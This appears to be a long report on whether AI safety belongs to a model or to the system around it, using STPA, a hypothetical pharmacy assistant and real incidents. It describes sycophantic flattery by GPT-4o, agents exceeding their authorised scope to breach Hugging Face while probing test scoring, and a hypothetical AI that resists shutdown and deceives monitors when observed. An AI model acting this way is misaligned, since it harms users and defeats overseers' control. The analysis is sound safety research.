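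| The assistant takes it | It gives the recorded dose when the doctor has since changed it (H-1), or tells a stranger about a patient's medicine (H-3) | It passes on routine questions when the queue is full, so urgent cases wait (H-2) |
| The assistant takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It answers before asking which strength of tablet the patient has (H-1) | It passes on an urgent case only after a long exchange of questions (H-2) |
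| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops after the first week's dose when the dose rises in the second week (H-1) | It withdraws the case before a pharmacist has replied (H-2) |

Each entry describes the real situation, not what the assistant's information suggests. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing an entry such as "gives the recorded dose when it wrongly believes the record is current", because the wrong belief is a cause, and causes belong in the next step. An analyst who included it here might overlook other causes of the same mistake.

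The entry about routine questions is easy to miss because passing a case to a pharmacist looks cautious. Hospital alarms can cause the same problem. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists sending too many alerts as an unsafe action of an early-warning system for newborn infections.

The table also shows a conflict. If a record might be out of date, giving the recorded dose could be dangerous, but at night, with no pharmacist on duty, giving no answer could be dangerous too. The chain cannot resolve this by making the assistant more cautious, but it could keep a pharmacist on call overnight or find a way to get a reliable dose from the clinic.

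The output test mainly covers one of the table's eight cells, the one where the assistant gives a wrong dose. Testers could add conversations where the assistant should pass the case on, since a grader can tell from the transcript whether it did. But the transcript does not show how many people are waiting for the pharmacist.

A safe action can also fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes its earlier action has succeeded. The assistant might send a case to the pharmacists' queue and tell the patient that someone will reply soon. If the queue's software rejects the case because a field is missing, no pharmacist will see it, even though a grader would pass the assistant's answer.

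### A record that updates a day late

On Monday afternoon a doctor halves a patient's dose of a blood thinner, from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, and tells her by phone. The clinic's computer sends changes to the pharmacy chain once a day, and Monday's batch has already gone, so the pharmacy's record will not change until Tuesday afternoon. That evening the patient is unsure what the doctor said and asks the assistant how much to take. The record still shows 5 mg, so the assistant tells her to take 5 mg. She takes twice the dose her doctor intended, which raises her risk of serious bleeding.

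The assistant followed its instructions, and the record system updated on schedule. The assistant's process model was wrong because the new dose had not yet reached the assistant. To complete the loss scenario, the analyst has to explain the delay. The chain chose daily updates years ago, when only pharmacists used the record and could ask patients at the counter about recent changes. Nobody reconsidered the schedule when the chain introduced the assistant, which tells patients the recorded dose directly.

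The grader passes the answer because it matches the record. A more accurate grader would pass it too, since the policy defines the right dose as the one in the record.

Finnish pharmacists have reported similar errors that involved no chatbot. In *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* (2026), Lohtaja, Schoultz and colleagues analysed 461 prescribing incidents that began outside the pharmacy. One patient received twice the intended amount of apixaban, a blood thinner, for two months because a medication list still showed the old dose of 5 mg. Another took too much of the diabetes drug metformin because the doctor had lowered the dose but left the old prescription active. A pregnant woman with asthma came to the pharmacy unsure about a change her doctor had described, and the written prescription still showed the old dose.

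The reports are voluntary, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are. In these cases, a pharmacist could notice the error by comparing what the patient said with the prescription. If patients ask the assistant instead, and it answers from the record, no pharmacist can make that comparison.

To estimate the size of the problem, suppose that 0.5% of conversations concern a dose that a doctor has changed within the past day:

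0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000

On this assumption, the service is in state H-1 in 1,000 conversations a day, and the grader marks none of the stale doses as harmful. Most of these patients may come to no harm, because the change was small or they remember what the doctor said, but they are still in a hazardous state.

This calculation is an addition to STPA, which does not produce probabilities. The pharmacy's analyst would have listed the late record whether it affected ten conversations a day or 1,000. The managers need that number to decide how urgently to fix the problem, and they could get it by comparing the times of conversations with the times of dose changes.

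Studies of real medication lists suggest that 0.5% is not an extreme assumption. In *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, Hammar, Mzil and Eiermann (2022) interviewed 327 patients about their printed lists. By the patients' own account, 3.4% of the prescriptions showed the wrong dose, and 19% of the patients had at least one such prescription. *Medicines Reconciliation in the Emergency Department* found a 53% higher rate of discrepancies per medicine in records last updated at least 115 days earlier than in those updated within the past 27 days.

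A wrong dose can therefore stay in a record for much longer than a day, and a faster feed from the clinics would not help if the doctor never entered the change. Stopped medicines are a related problem. *CancelRx implementation* cites a 2012 study in which pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the medicines that prescribers had discontinued.

The chain could reduce the danger in several ways:

- The clinics could send dose changes every hour. If patients asked at a steady rate throughout the day after a change, this would cut the 1,000 conversations to about 42. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because people are most likely to ask soon after seeing the doctor.
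- The assistant could tell patients when the record was last updated and ask whether anyone has changed the dose since. The Swedish patients often recognised errors in their lists, which suggests that this would help, but it would not help someone who had misunderstood the doctor.
- When a changed dose arrives, the record system could check whether the assistant has given out the old one since the doctor changed it, and alert a pharmacist to call the patient. This would satisfy the constraint on detecting a wrong dose, but the call might come after the patient had taken it.

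The testers can also use the scenario. Leveson and Thomas list test cases among the things analysts can produce from STPA. A new prompt could contain an old record and a patient who mentions a change that afternoon, with a rule that the assistant must not simply repeat the recorded dose. This would test whether the model detects the conflict. The test would not help with cases where the patient never mentions the change, because there would be no conflict to detect, so the chain would still have to fix the record.

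### Harmful answers that reach nobody

An output can also be harmful without putting the service in a hazardous state. Suppose a parent asks about a child's medicine and the model writes a dose ten times too high. In normal use, the blocking program detects that the dose exceeds the safe maximum, withholds the answer and sends the case to a pharmacist, who replies within minutes with the right dose. The output test counts this answer among the six in 2,000 because the testers had switched the program off. The figure of 600 harmful answers a day therefore covers what the model writes, and patients receive fewer.

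The analyst still lists the tenfold dose as an unsafe control action, despite the safeguard. Counting such answers also helps the chain, because a model whose answers often need blocking will cause harm when the blocking program stops working.

Other answers break a rule without endangering the patient. The policy might require an alcohol warning for a certain medicine, and the grader would mark an answer harmful for leaving it out even if the patient never drinks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found some real cases of this kind. When given information about the user, their judge changed between 5.6% and 9.9% of the high-risk ratings to low-risk, usually because the assumed danger did not apply to that person.

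### A fault that appears only in testing

Now suppose the model gives overdose amounts when a patient asks for the answer as a rhyme. It writes "three big spoons" where the safe dose is one small spoon, and the blocking program lets this through because it only detects amounts in milligrams and millilitres. Parents sometimes ask for rhymes to make medicine less frightening for their children.

STPA would lead the analyst to "gives a dose above the safe maximum" and to a general cause, poor wording in the model's output. It would not identify requests for rhymes as a specific cause, because nobody wrote a rule about them that the analyst could read, so someone has to test the assistant by asking for a rhyme.

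Whether a random test finds the fault depends on how often it occurs. If it affects a share *f* of conversations, the chance that 2,000 representative prompts reveal it at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)²⁰⁰⁰

A fault that affected 200 conversations a day, or 0.1%, would appear in such a test about 86% of the time. One that affected 20 a day would appear only about 18% of the time, but it could still injure several patients in a week. Testers can improve these odds by deliberately trying many unusual styles, but the harmful-output rate would then no longer reflect ordinary use. Once they find this fault, the analyst can add it to the loss scenarios and ask why the blocking program missed the spoons.

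### The four combinations

Every conversation falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the grader would mark an output harmful and whether the service is in a hazardous state. With the invented figures, about 600 conversations a day contain a harmful output, and the blocking program stops some of these outputs. Another 1,000 contain a stale dose but no output marked harmful. If there were no other hazards, the remaining 198,400 would involve neither a harmful output nor a hazardous state. These totals ignore the few conversations with both a stale dose and a harmful output.

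A better model could reduce the 600 to zero without changing the 1,000, and a faster record could do the reverse.

| | The service is in a hazardous state | The service is not in a hazardous state |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader marks the output harmful** | The patient receives an overdose amount in a rhyme. The output test can find it. STPA identifies the unsafe action but not the wording that triggers it. | The blocking program stops a tenfold dose. The output test counts it. STPA lists the unsafe action in case the program fails. |
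| **The grader does not mark the output harmful** | The patient receives the old dose from a late record. The output test counts a pass. STPA can find the scenario. | The patient receives the right, current dose. The output test counts a pass. STPA identifies the constraints that keep the service in this state. |

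## Whether a model can be called safe apart from its use

The pharmacy's assistant gives the same answer, 5 mg, to a patient whose record is current and to one whose doctor halved the dose that afternoon. The model works the same way both times, but its answer is right for the first patient and dangerous for the second. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that nobody can call a model safe without saying what people will use it for. Others reply that some of a model's dangers are present however people use it.

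### Why critics say safety depends on use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety has no answer until someone specifies a context. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on who receives it, what they do with it and what protections surround them.
2. The model usually has no access to these facts.
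3. A test of the model alone leaves them out too.
4. Such a test therefore cannot settle whether using the model will be safe.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask a colleague to open a file. Because the danger is in the file, which the model never receives, a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

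Disinformation works in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could use even a model that never wrote a false sentence, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards.

The problem would remain however well the model understood language. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the same email about a deadline and an attachment, and ten of them are phishers. The requests are identical, so the model has to treat all 10,000 people alike. If it complies, it helps ten criminals, and if it refuses, it turns away 9,990 honest users. Refusing does more good than harm only if:

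q × H > (1 − q) × B

Here *q* is the malicious share of requests, *H* is the average harm from helping a malicious user, and *B* is the average benefit from helping an honest one. If *q* is 0.1%, refusing is worthwhile only if the harm from helping one phisher is at least about a thousand times the benefit from helping one honest person. The inequality is not in the essay, but it expresses the essay's point, because a developer cannot find *q*, *H* or *B* by examining the model.

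Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use a model's outputs. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already stop phishing emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. The essay deals mainly with misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also say that testing and training models has some use, but that safety needs much more.

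Safety engineering leads to a similar conclusion. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's work to AI and gives the example of software that predicts crime. Its developers can adjust the model until its predictions pass a statistical test of fairness. Officers who already police some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there. Those arrests become training data for the next model, so the bias returns through a process outside the software.

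*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from aviation. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that the pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. The subsystem's safety in the tanker was little evidence that it would be safe in the 737 MAX.

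They also describe a model that helped American healthcare providers choose patients for extra care. It measured how ill patients were by their past healthcare costs. Black patients spend less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A cost forecast might work well for planning a budget, but it becomes harmful when someone uses it to decide who needs care.

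Kroll and colleagues extend this argument to a single large model, even though it may seem to replace many interacting parts with one. They say that such a model still combines a vast number of components, inputs and human choices, and that treating it as one component only hides them. They consider good benchmark results necessary but not enough to establish safety.

### "Safe general-purpose AI"

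Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes the strongest version of the claim in a reply to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in early 2025. The report defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", nearly the same unit of safety that the laboratories use. Dobbe objects that this definition describes reliability rather than safety.

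A model's accuracy does not determine whether its use is safe. More accurate facial recognition is also a better tool for persecuting a group, and flights stay safe even when weather forecasts are wrong.

Dobbe concludes that "AI models cannot be safe in isolation" and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Engineers can set a safety goal only for a system in a particular setting, and they derive each component's requirements from that goal. A general-purpose model has no particular setting, so engineers cannot derive its requirements. Dobbe adds that more general systems enter more complex situations, which bring their own hazards. For many safety-critical jobs, he would use a simpler model or no model at all.

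His argument supports a narrower conclusion than the word "oxymoron" suggests. If no model is safe in isolation, nobody can certify a general-purpose model for every use at once, but a particular service that contains such a model could still be safe. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it. Snover accepts that safety belongs to the system, and infers that engineers can make even a very powerful model safe by putting it in a narrow enough one. With only two possible answers, though, the model is no longer general-purpose in that service.

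A model can also have properties that matter for safety before anyone chooses a use for it. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares two identical metal rods in a car, one that meets a safety standard and one that has no standard to meet. The car is equally safe with either, though the commenter thinks it unwise to use the rod without a standard. A component can be safe enough for a job even if nobody has shown that it is.

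The rod's maker can state the load it will bear within a range of temperatures. This rating describes the rod, although a car designer still has to decide whether the rod is good enough. A laboratory could rate a model in the same way, for example by reporting how often it repeats an out-of-date dose when a patient mentions a recent change. Rating a language model is harder because nobody has a list of the conditions that matter, as engineers do for a rod. Those conditions can include a parent's request for a rhyme, which can make the model's answer dangerous.

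Cullen (2024) takes a middle position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Cullen argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which dangers call for which measures.

### Knowledge that is dangerous in most hands

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt from their argument outputs that do harm in almost any setting, such as sexual images of children. No legitimate user benefits from such images, so *B* is zero and a model should refuse to produce them, however few of the requests are malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor also exempt copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

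Knowledge about weapons is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the difficult parts were obtaining materials, working safely in a laboratory and spreading the agent. They criticised an OpenAI study for measuring only how much a language model helped people find information. Most questions that arise in creating pathogens concern synthetic biology in general, so they argued that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped an attacker.

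OpenAI's later training method weakens this last step. It lets a model give a general answer without dangerous detail, rather than choose between full help and refusal. This works when the danger grows with the amount of detail, as with explosives, but not for a phishing email, which has no dangerous detail to leave out.

Models have also begun to do some of the difficult work themselves. GPT-6 Astra found unreported flaws in a browser's engine and wrote programs to exploit them. Such a program endangers every user of the browser until someone fixes the flaw, so *H* is very large, and even a tiny share of malicious users could justify a refusal.

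Context still matters, because the browser's maker needs the same program to find and repair the flaw. If an attacker and the maker type the same request, the model cannot distinguish between them. A laboratory can check who is asking before it gives access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but this protection is part of the service, not the model. A test shows that the model has a dangerous ability, and the laboratory then has to decide who may use it.

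This division of labour is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They argue that people can always misuse a model, so testers should stop asking whether misuse is possible and look for early warnings of what attackers will soon be able to do. The laboratories' capability thresholds serve much the same purpose. On dangerous knowledge, then, the critics and the laboratories agree more than the essay's title suggests.

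### Developers who control only the model

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up most of the controls around it. It seems to follow that the model itself has to be safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude instead that if most protection lies outside the model, publishing the weights may add less danger than people suppose. They propose measuring the marginal risk, which is the extra risk compared with existing models and other technology. Working with a larger group of researchers, they found that the marginal risk was low for open models that search for software flaws and substantial for open models that make intimate images of people without their consent. The judgement on software flaws is from early 2024, when no model could do what Astra can, so it may not hold for a model like Astra with public weights.

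They also describe advantages of closed models that a developer loses by publishing the weights. A company that runs its own service can review hundreds of requests from one account, which makes misuse much easier to recognise than it is in a single message. After an attack, investigators can use this history as evidence of the user's intent. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter people from misusing the model.

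Output tests therefore matter most to developers of open-weight models, but a good score doesn't make a model safe to publish. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for intimate images of real people. Whether publishing it is acceptable depends on how many people will remove its refusal training, what other tools they already have, and how quickly websites take the images down. The developer needs to find out about these things before publishing, even if it can't influence them.

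### Thousands of systems and no single analysis

A general-purpose model may help run a pharmacy, a school and a bank on the same day, and no laboratory can analyse every service built on its model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about a failed update, said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. If safety depends on use, as the critics argue, establishing it seems to require more analyses than anyone could carry out.

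Laboratories also run their own services, though, and these have an identifiable owner, known users and a definite boundary. Examples are ChatGPT and a laboratory's use of its own models for programming and research. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed the second example with STPA and two related methods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*.

They used public documents to describe a generic laboratory whose coding agent can change the company's software. They drew the system boundary around the company. Their six losses include "loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase", which could build up gradually without a dramatic failure. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use.

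Checking for this hazard requires both testing and analysis, because only tests reveal the model's abilities and an analyst must compare those abilities with the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using both, and present their methods as complementary to model tests. They also warn that different analysts could produce different lists of hazards from the same sources.

When other companies build services on a laboratory's model, they and the laboratory have to divide the safety work because each has information the other needs. Only the pharmacy chain knows that its records arrive a day late. The laboratory can discover that its models give careless answers in rhyme, which the chain might never think to test. If the laboratory published only an overall score, it would give the chain the kind of evidence Boeing gave its regulators, from a setting that might differ from the chain's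 in important ways.

The division can also become an excuse. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that leave difficult decisions to a "human in the loop" who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. When a medical chatbot recommends medicines that should not be taken together, the nurse who failed to notice gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

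### A model with aims of its own

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example depends on a person with bad intentions. Many AI safety researchers worry about a different case, misalignment, in which training leaves a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A model that consistently resisted being switched off might do so in a pharmacy, a bank or a laboratory. The setting would affect how much damage the model could do, but would not explain its resistance.

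The danger could also arise before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals for regulation fail to address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

The critics have not fully answered this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly set it aside by limiting their essay to misuse. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI", especially from hypothetical future inventions, because they think such questions distract from how real components interact. They may be right about the distraction, but that does not show that a model's learned goals cannot cause harm.

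STPA gives the critics a better answer, because it already covers controllers that have goals. Leveson writes that analysts can use it to identify loss scenarios with both intentional and unintentional causes. A hostile employee and a confused one can both take an unsafe control action, and designers need constraints against both.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this idea to AI. In their account, an AI can be a controller that makes decisions, or part of the process that people control. They work out one scenario as follows:

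- **Hazard:** the system no longer satisfies one of its safety constraints.
- **Unsafe control action:** the operators do not switch the AI off, or leave it running for too long.
- **Cause:** the operators assume that the AI has the goals its designers intended. It has different goals, and obeys commands only when they do not get in the way.

The operators have made the same kind of mistake as the pilots in Moscow, who were wrong about the state of their aircraft. An analyst could derive the constraint that operators must be able to stop the AI without its cooperation. The designers could then look for ways to satisfy it, such as a power switch that no software can control.

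This approach is harder to apply to more capable AI. STPA can list "the AI has different goals" as a possible cause, but it provides no way to check whether this is true, so someone has to examine the model. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers want.

Another difficulty is that an AI could distort the feedback its operators rely on. If it could recognise a test, it might behave well only while they were watching, and the feedback would be most misleading when they needed it most. A wheel sensor can be slow, noisy or broken, but it doesn't work out what the brake computer expects and send that. Human staff can also deceive their managers, and Barrett and colleagues note that a chief executive already controls an organisation with far more collective intelligence than any one person. They add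 that AI may differ in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive people.

A control structure also includes only the paths its analysts drew. A skilled agent might find a new way to reach another computer or communicate with another agent, and the diagram would have no arrow for the analysts to examine. Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several AI agents and systems that improve themselves for future work.

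They also leave open whether their framework could work for an AI far more intelligent than people. If no control structure could be effective for such an AI, an analysis might at least show its designers that they should not build it. That would be valuable, but the reason not to build it would lie largely in the model's abilities and goals. On this question, defenders of model-level safety have the stronger case if they have tests that can detect those goals.

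### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The arguments so far rely heavily on invented cases. Four real incidents show how much of the danger came from the model and how much from its surroundings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

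OpenAI said that its tests of the update had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried it had liked it. It had no test specifically for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers had found the model "slightly off" and that OpenAI released the update anyway.

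A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes part of the company's explanation. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In STAMP's terms, OpenAI was the controller and the buttons supplied its feedback. The buttons recorded whether a reply pleased someone at that moment, but not whether it had helped them a week later.

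The same agreeable reply was much more dangerous for some users than for others. Praising a plan to stop taking medicine could lead to a user's death, while praise for a bad poem does little harm. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's admission that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that this had not been a primary focus. OpenAI raised concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour, so its account describes a hazardous state more than a known loss.

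The incident supports both sides. The change was in the model, and OpenAI ended it by restoring an older one, without changing the interface or its users' circumstances. A good output test would probably have found the problem once someone thought to write it, and OpenAI could have run it on each new version. GPT-4o in ChatGPT had five major updates after its launch, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models. But the reason to write the test came from knowing how people used the product. An analyst who had listed "a user in distress relies on ChatGPT's advice" would have had a reason to ask what happened when the model agreed with everything.

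### People in distress in long conversations

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Single-prompt tests miss this weakness, but longer test conversations like OpenAI's can reveal it. The weakness belongs to the model in the sense that it would appear in any product that allowed such conversations.

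Other conditions are outside the model. A person in crisis may talk to a chatbot for weeks while nobody who could help them knows about it. An analyst would treat this as a hazardous state even if every reply were kind and accurate, and would ask who could notice, how, and what they could do. An output test could check whether the model mentions a helpline, but not whether anyone answers the calls. Possible controls include a route to a trained person, breaks in long sessions, and a way to alert someone the user trusts.

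In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 750,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users it had reported in April. The estimate describes the state of the people using the service, so it is closer to STPA's idea of a hazard than to a harmful-output rate. It doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed. To find that out, OpenAI would need to know what happened after the conversations.

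This incident supports the critics' position more than the GPT-4o update does. A better model would have reduced the danger, but no reply could have given the people most at risk what they needed.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were being tested on their hacking skills. Attacking a computer was their task, so a rule that classed every exploit as a harmful output would have made the test impossible. Their actions became harmful because the target belonged to another company and was outside the test.

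The system around the agents was also in a hazardous state. Agents with strong hacking skills were able to act beyond their authorised scope, and OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. Hugging Face suffered the loss, a breach of its security, although it had no control over the test. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had taken part, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. Testing one agent at a time could have missed how the agents worked together.

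So far this is a strong case for system-level analysis. The same agents on isolated and closely monitored computers might have attempted the same attack without reaching anyone. The order to attack also came from the test's designers, not from a model acting alone.

OpenAI's later experiment with decoy targets supports the view that a model can be called safe or unsafe apart from its use. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra ran in the same environment, and only Sol went after the decoys, so the difference must have come from the models. Testers can therefore measure how readily a model leaves its authorised scope, and this tendency matters for safety.

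### Grok's images of real people

In early 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. The images themselves were the harm, because the people shown lost control over their own likeness as soon as others could see them. Nobody had to take a further step, such as following instructions or building a weapon, for the harm to occur.

A tester could find this problem by asking for such an image and looking at the result, without a diagram of the surrounding system. The rate of harmful outputs for these requests would have been close to a count of losses, because each image that a user shared could injure someone.

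Narayanan and Kapoor's essay originally listed intimate images made without consent among the exceptions to their rule that safety depends on context. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person pictured has agreed. Two requests can be identical even though one person consented and the other didn't, so consent is part of the context and the rule applies to these images too.

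They nevertheless think that refusing all nude images is a worthwhile trade, while refusing all emails is not. The developer lacks context in both cases, but under the inequality it can justify refusing all nude images without knowing who consented, because the harm to an unwilling person is severe and the benefit to honest users is modest.

Of the four incidents, this is the best evidence for the laboratories' approach. A refusal by the model prevents the image from being made. Controls outside the model still matter, because a service could limit the damage by restricting who may edit photographs, stopping images from appearing in public and removing them quickly.

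### Evidence that would separate the two views

None of these incidents can settle the question, because in each of them the model and its surroundings contributed together. A better test would combine several models with several services and count how often each combination entered a hazardous state. Suppose the pharmacy chain tried three models, first with daily records and then with hourly ones, and obtained these invented results:

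| Model | Hazardous states per 10,000 conversations, daily records | Hazardous states per 10,000 conversations, hourly records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 |
| B | 30 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 9 |

Every model is safer with hourly records, as the critics would expect. But B is twice as safe as A in both services, so "B is safer than A" would be a meaningful statement about the two models, at least for pharmacies like this one. The ranking of A and C reverses between the services, so nobody could say which was safer without naming the service. Model C might question every patient about recent changes, which prevents mistakes when records are late but delays urgent cases when records are current.

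The dispute therefore depends on whether real models behave more like A and B or like A and C. Existing results are mixed. In the DiagSafe tests, the order of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's model reversed when the requests were disguised. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge changed many of its safety ratings when given more information about the user. The decoy test found a large difference between two models in one setting but did not show whether that difference would persist in others.

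Laboratories and their customers could run the full comparison on products already in use. They would need to agree on the hazardous states in advance and record them even when nobody was hurt. They would also have to find out, with users' consent, what some people did after their conversations ended. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well their monitoring worked, and asked for regular transparency reports.

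If the ranking of models stayed the same across many services, a school or pharmacy could use a laboratory's scores to choose a model before doing its own hazard analysis. If the ranking often changed, each score would apply only to settings like the one the testers used.

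## Who decides what counts as a loss or a harmful output

Someone has to decide what qualifies as a hazardous state or a harmful output before anyone can count them. In STPA, stakeholders name the losses, while a laboratory usually writes the content policy for its own output tests. If the losses or the policy leave out someone's interests, harm to that person may not affect the results.

### The stakeholders' list

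Leveson and Thomas let managers, regulators or customers set the list of losses, which can include any loss a stakeholder finds unacceptable. If nobody names a loss, analysts are unlikely to discover it in the later steps. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down any losses they deliberately exclude, which lets a reviewer question the exclusion, but this record will not include losses that nobody thought of.

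The handbook's steps for identifying losses do not explain how to find stakeholders beyond the system's users, producers, customers and operators. One of the sample hazards is that an unmanned aircraft "does not complete surveillance mission", which its operator would call a loss of mission. The people being watched might consider a successful mission the loss, but analysts may never learn this without asking them.

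Bystanders often get some protection without anyone consulting them. The handbook's sample losses include injury to people and damage to objects outside the vehicle, so a pedestrian's death counts as a loss even if no pedestrian helped define the losses. But the people who define them may not notice when their wording excludes someone.

The pharmacy chain's list has a gap of this kind, because its privacy hazard covers only "a patient's health data". Suppose a woman asks the assistant whether her husband's heavy drinking could affect a medicine they keep at home, and the assistant saves the question in her record. Her husband has never used the pharmacy, so he is not a patient and the hazard as written does not cover the information about him. He would probably have pointed this out if someone had asked him.

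### The company's policy

A laboratory that defines harmful outputs through its content policy has fewer people to consult, because it can write the policy alone. When OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime, it changed which answers counted as harmful in every later test that used the policy.

Such a change can alter a harmful-output rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a grader marks 40 of 2,000 responses as harmful, and 12 of them are false statements about real people. If the company decides to permit those statements, the rate falls:

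40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%

28 ÷ 2,000 = 1.4%

The people described in the 12 responses are no better off.

Users have some influence over a model, for example through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A person falsely accused of a crime in a response usually doesn't see the conversation, so they can't rate the response. The same is true of the owner of a copied text or a person shown in an image that someone else requested.

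AILuminate's categories include defamation, privacy and intellectual property, so its designers considered people outside the conversation. But MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, is an industry consortium, and including a category that protects people is different from letting them help write it. OpenAI went a little further when it asked outside reviewers to judge responses without showing them its policy. They could disagree with OpenAI about a particular answer, but they judged only responses about illicit behaviour, so they had no occasion to say that the policy left out a whole subject.

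A company has practical reasons to write the detailed rules itself. A grader needs instructions precise enough to apply thousands of times, and a public meeting is unlikely to produce them. The company can also revise its rules quickly after an incident. But these reasons only concern the wording of the rules, so a wider group could still decide which kinds of harm the policy must cover and leave the company to write instructions for each one.

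### Losses as a laboratory's executives see them

STPA does not guarantee a wider list than a company would write for itself. Carlucci and colleagues, who analysed a generic AI laboratory's use of its own coding agent, took the developers and company executives as the stakeholders. They listed six losses:

- intellectual property or proprietary information
- the integrity of the company's ethical standards or safety policies
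- the company's reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

None of these is the death or injury of a person, although the paper is about loss of control over AI. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their choice "appears to understate the stakes". They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder affected by the laboratory's outputs. If a model is stolen, for example, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. They kept the levels apart because combining them would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too vague to produce useful requirements.

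This is a reasonable way to keep an analysis manageable, but STPA does not require it. The system boundary limits which hazards an analysis lists, but not which losses. The losses for a nuclear plant, for example, can include deaths in a nearby city. Carlucci and colleagues could have added "death or injury of people outside the company" to their losses and kept the boundary around the laboratory.

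The extra loss might not have changed their eight hazards much. One of them is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect and stop a problem, which could endanger outsiders as well as the company. But a laboratory might give this hazard a higher priority if the list linked it to deaths as well as lost revenue.

The list also affects how analysts describe an incident. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, an analyst using the six losses would have recorded damage to OpenAI's reputation and perhaps its legal standing. The analyst would have recorded Hugging Face's own loss only through its effects on OpenAI.

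### Physical harm, distress and injustice

Even if all stakeholders were represented, they would have to agree on which kinds of harm count. Safety engineers have traditionally focused on physical harm to people and property, and more recently to the environment. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for this in *Risk of What?*, a draft from a group at the University of York. Almost everyone agrees that physical harm is bad, which keeps it out of political arguments. Investigators can usually see and measure it. Older machines also had few ways of causing other kinds of harm.

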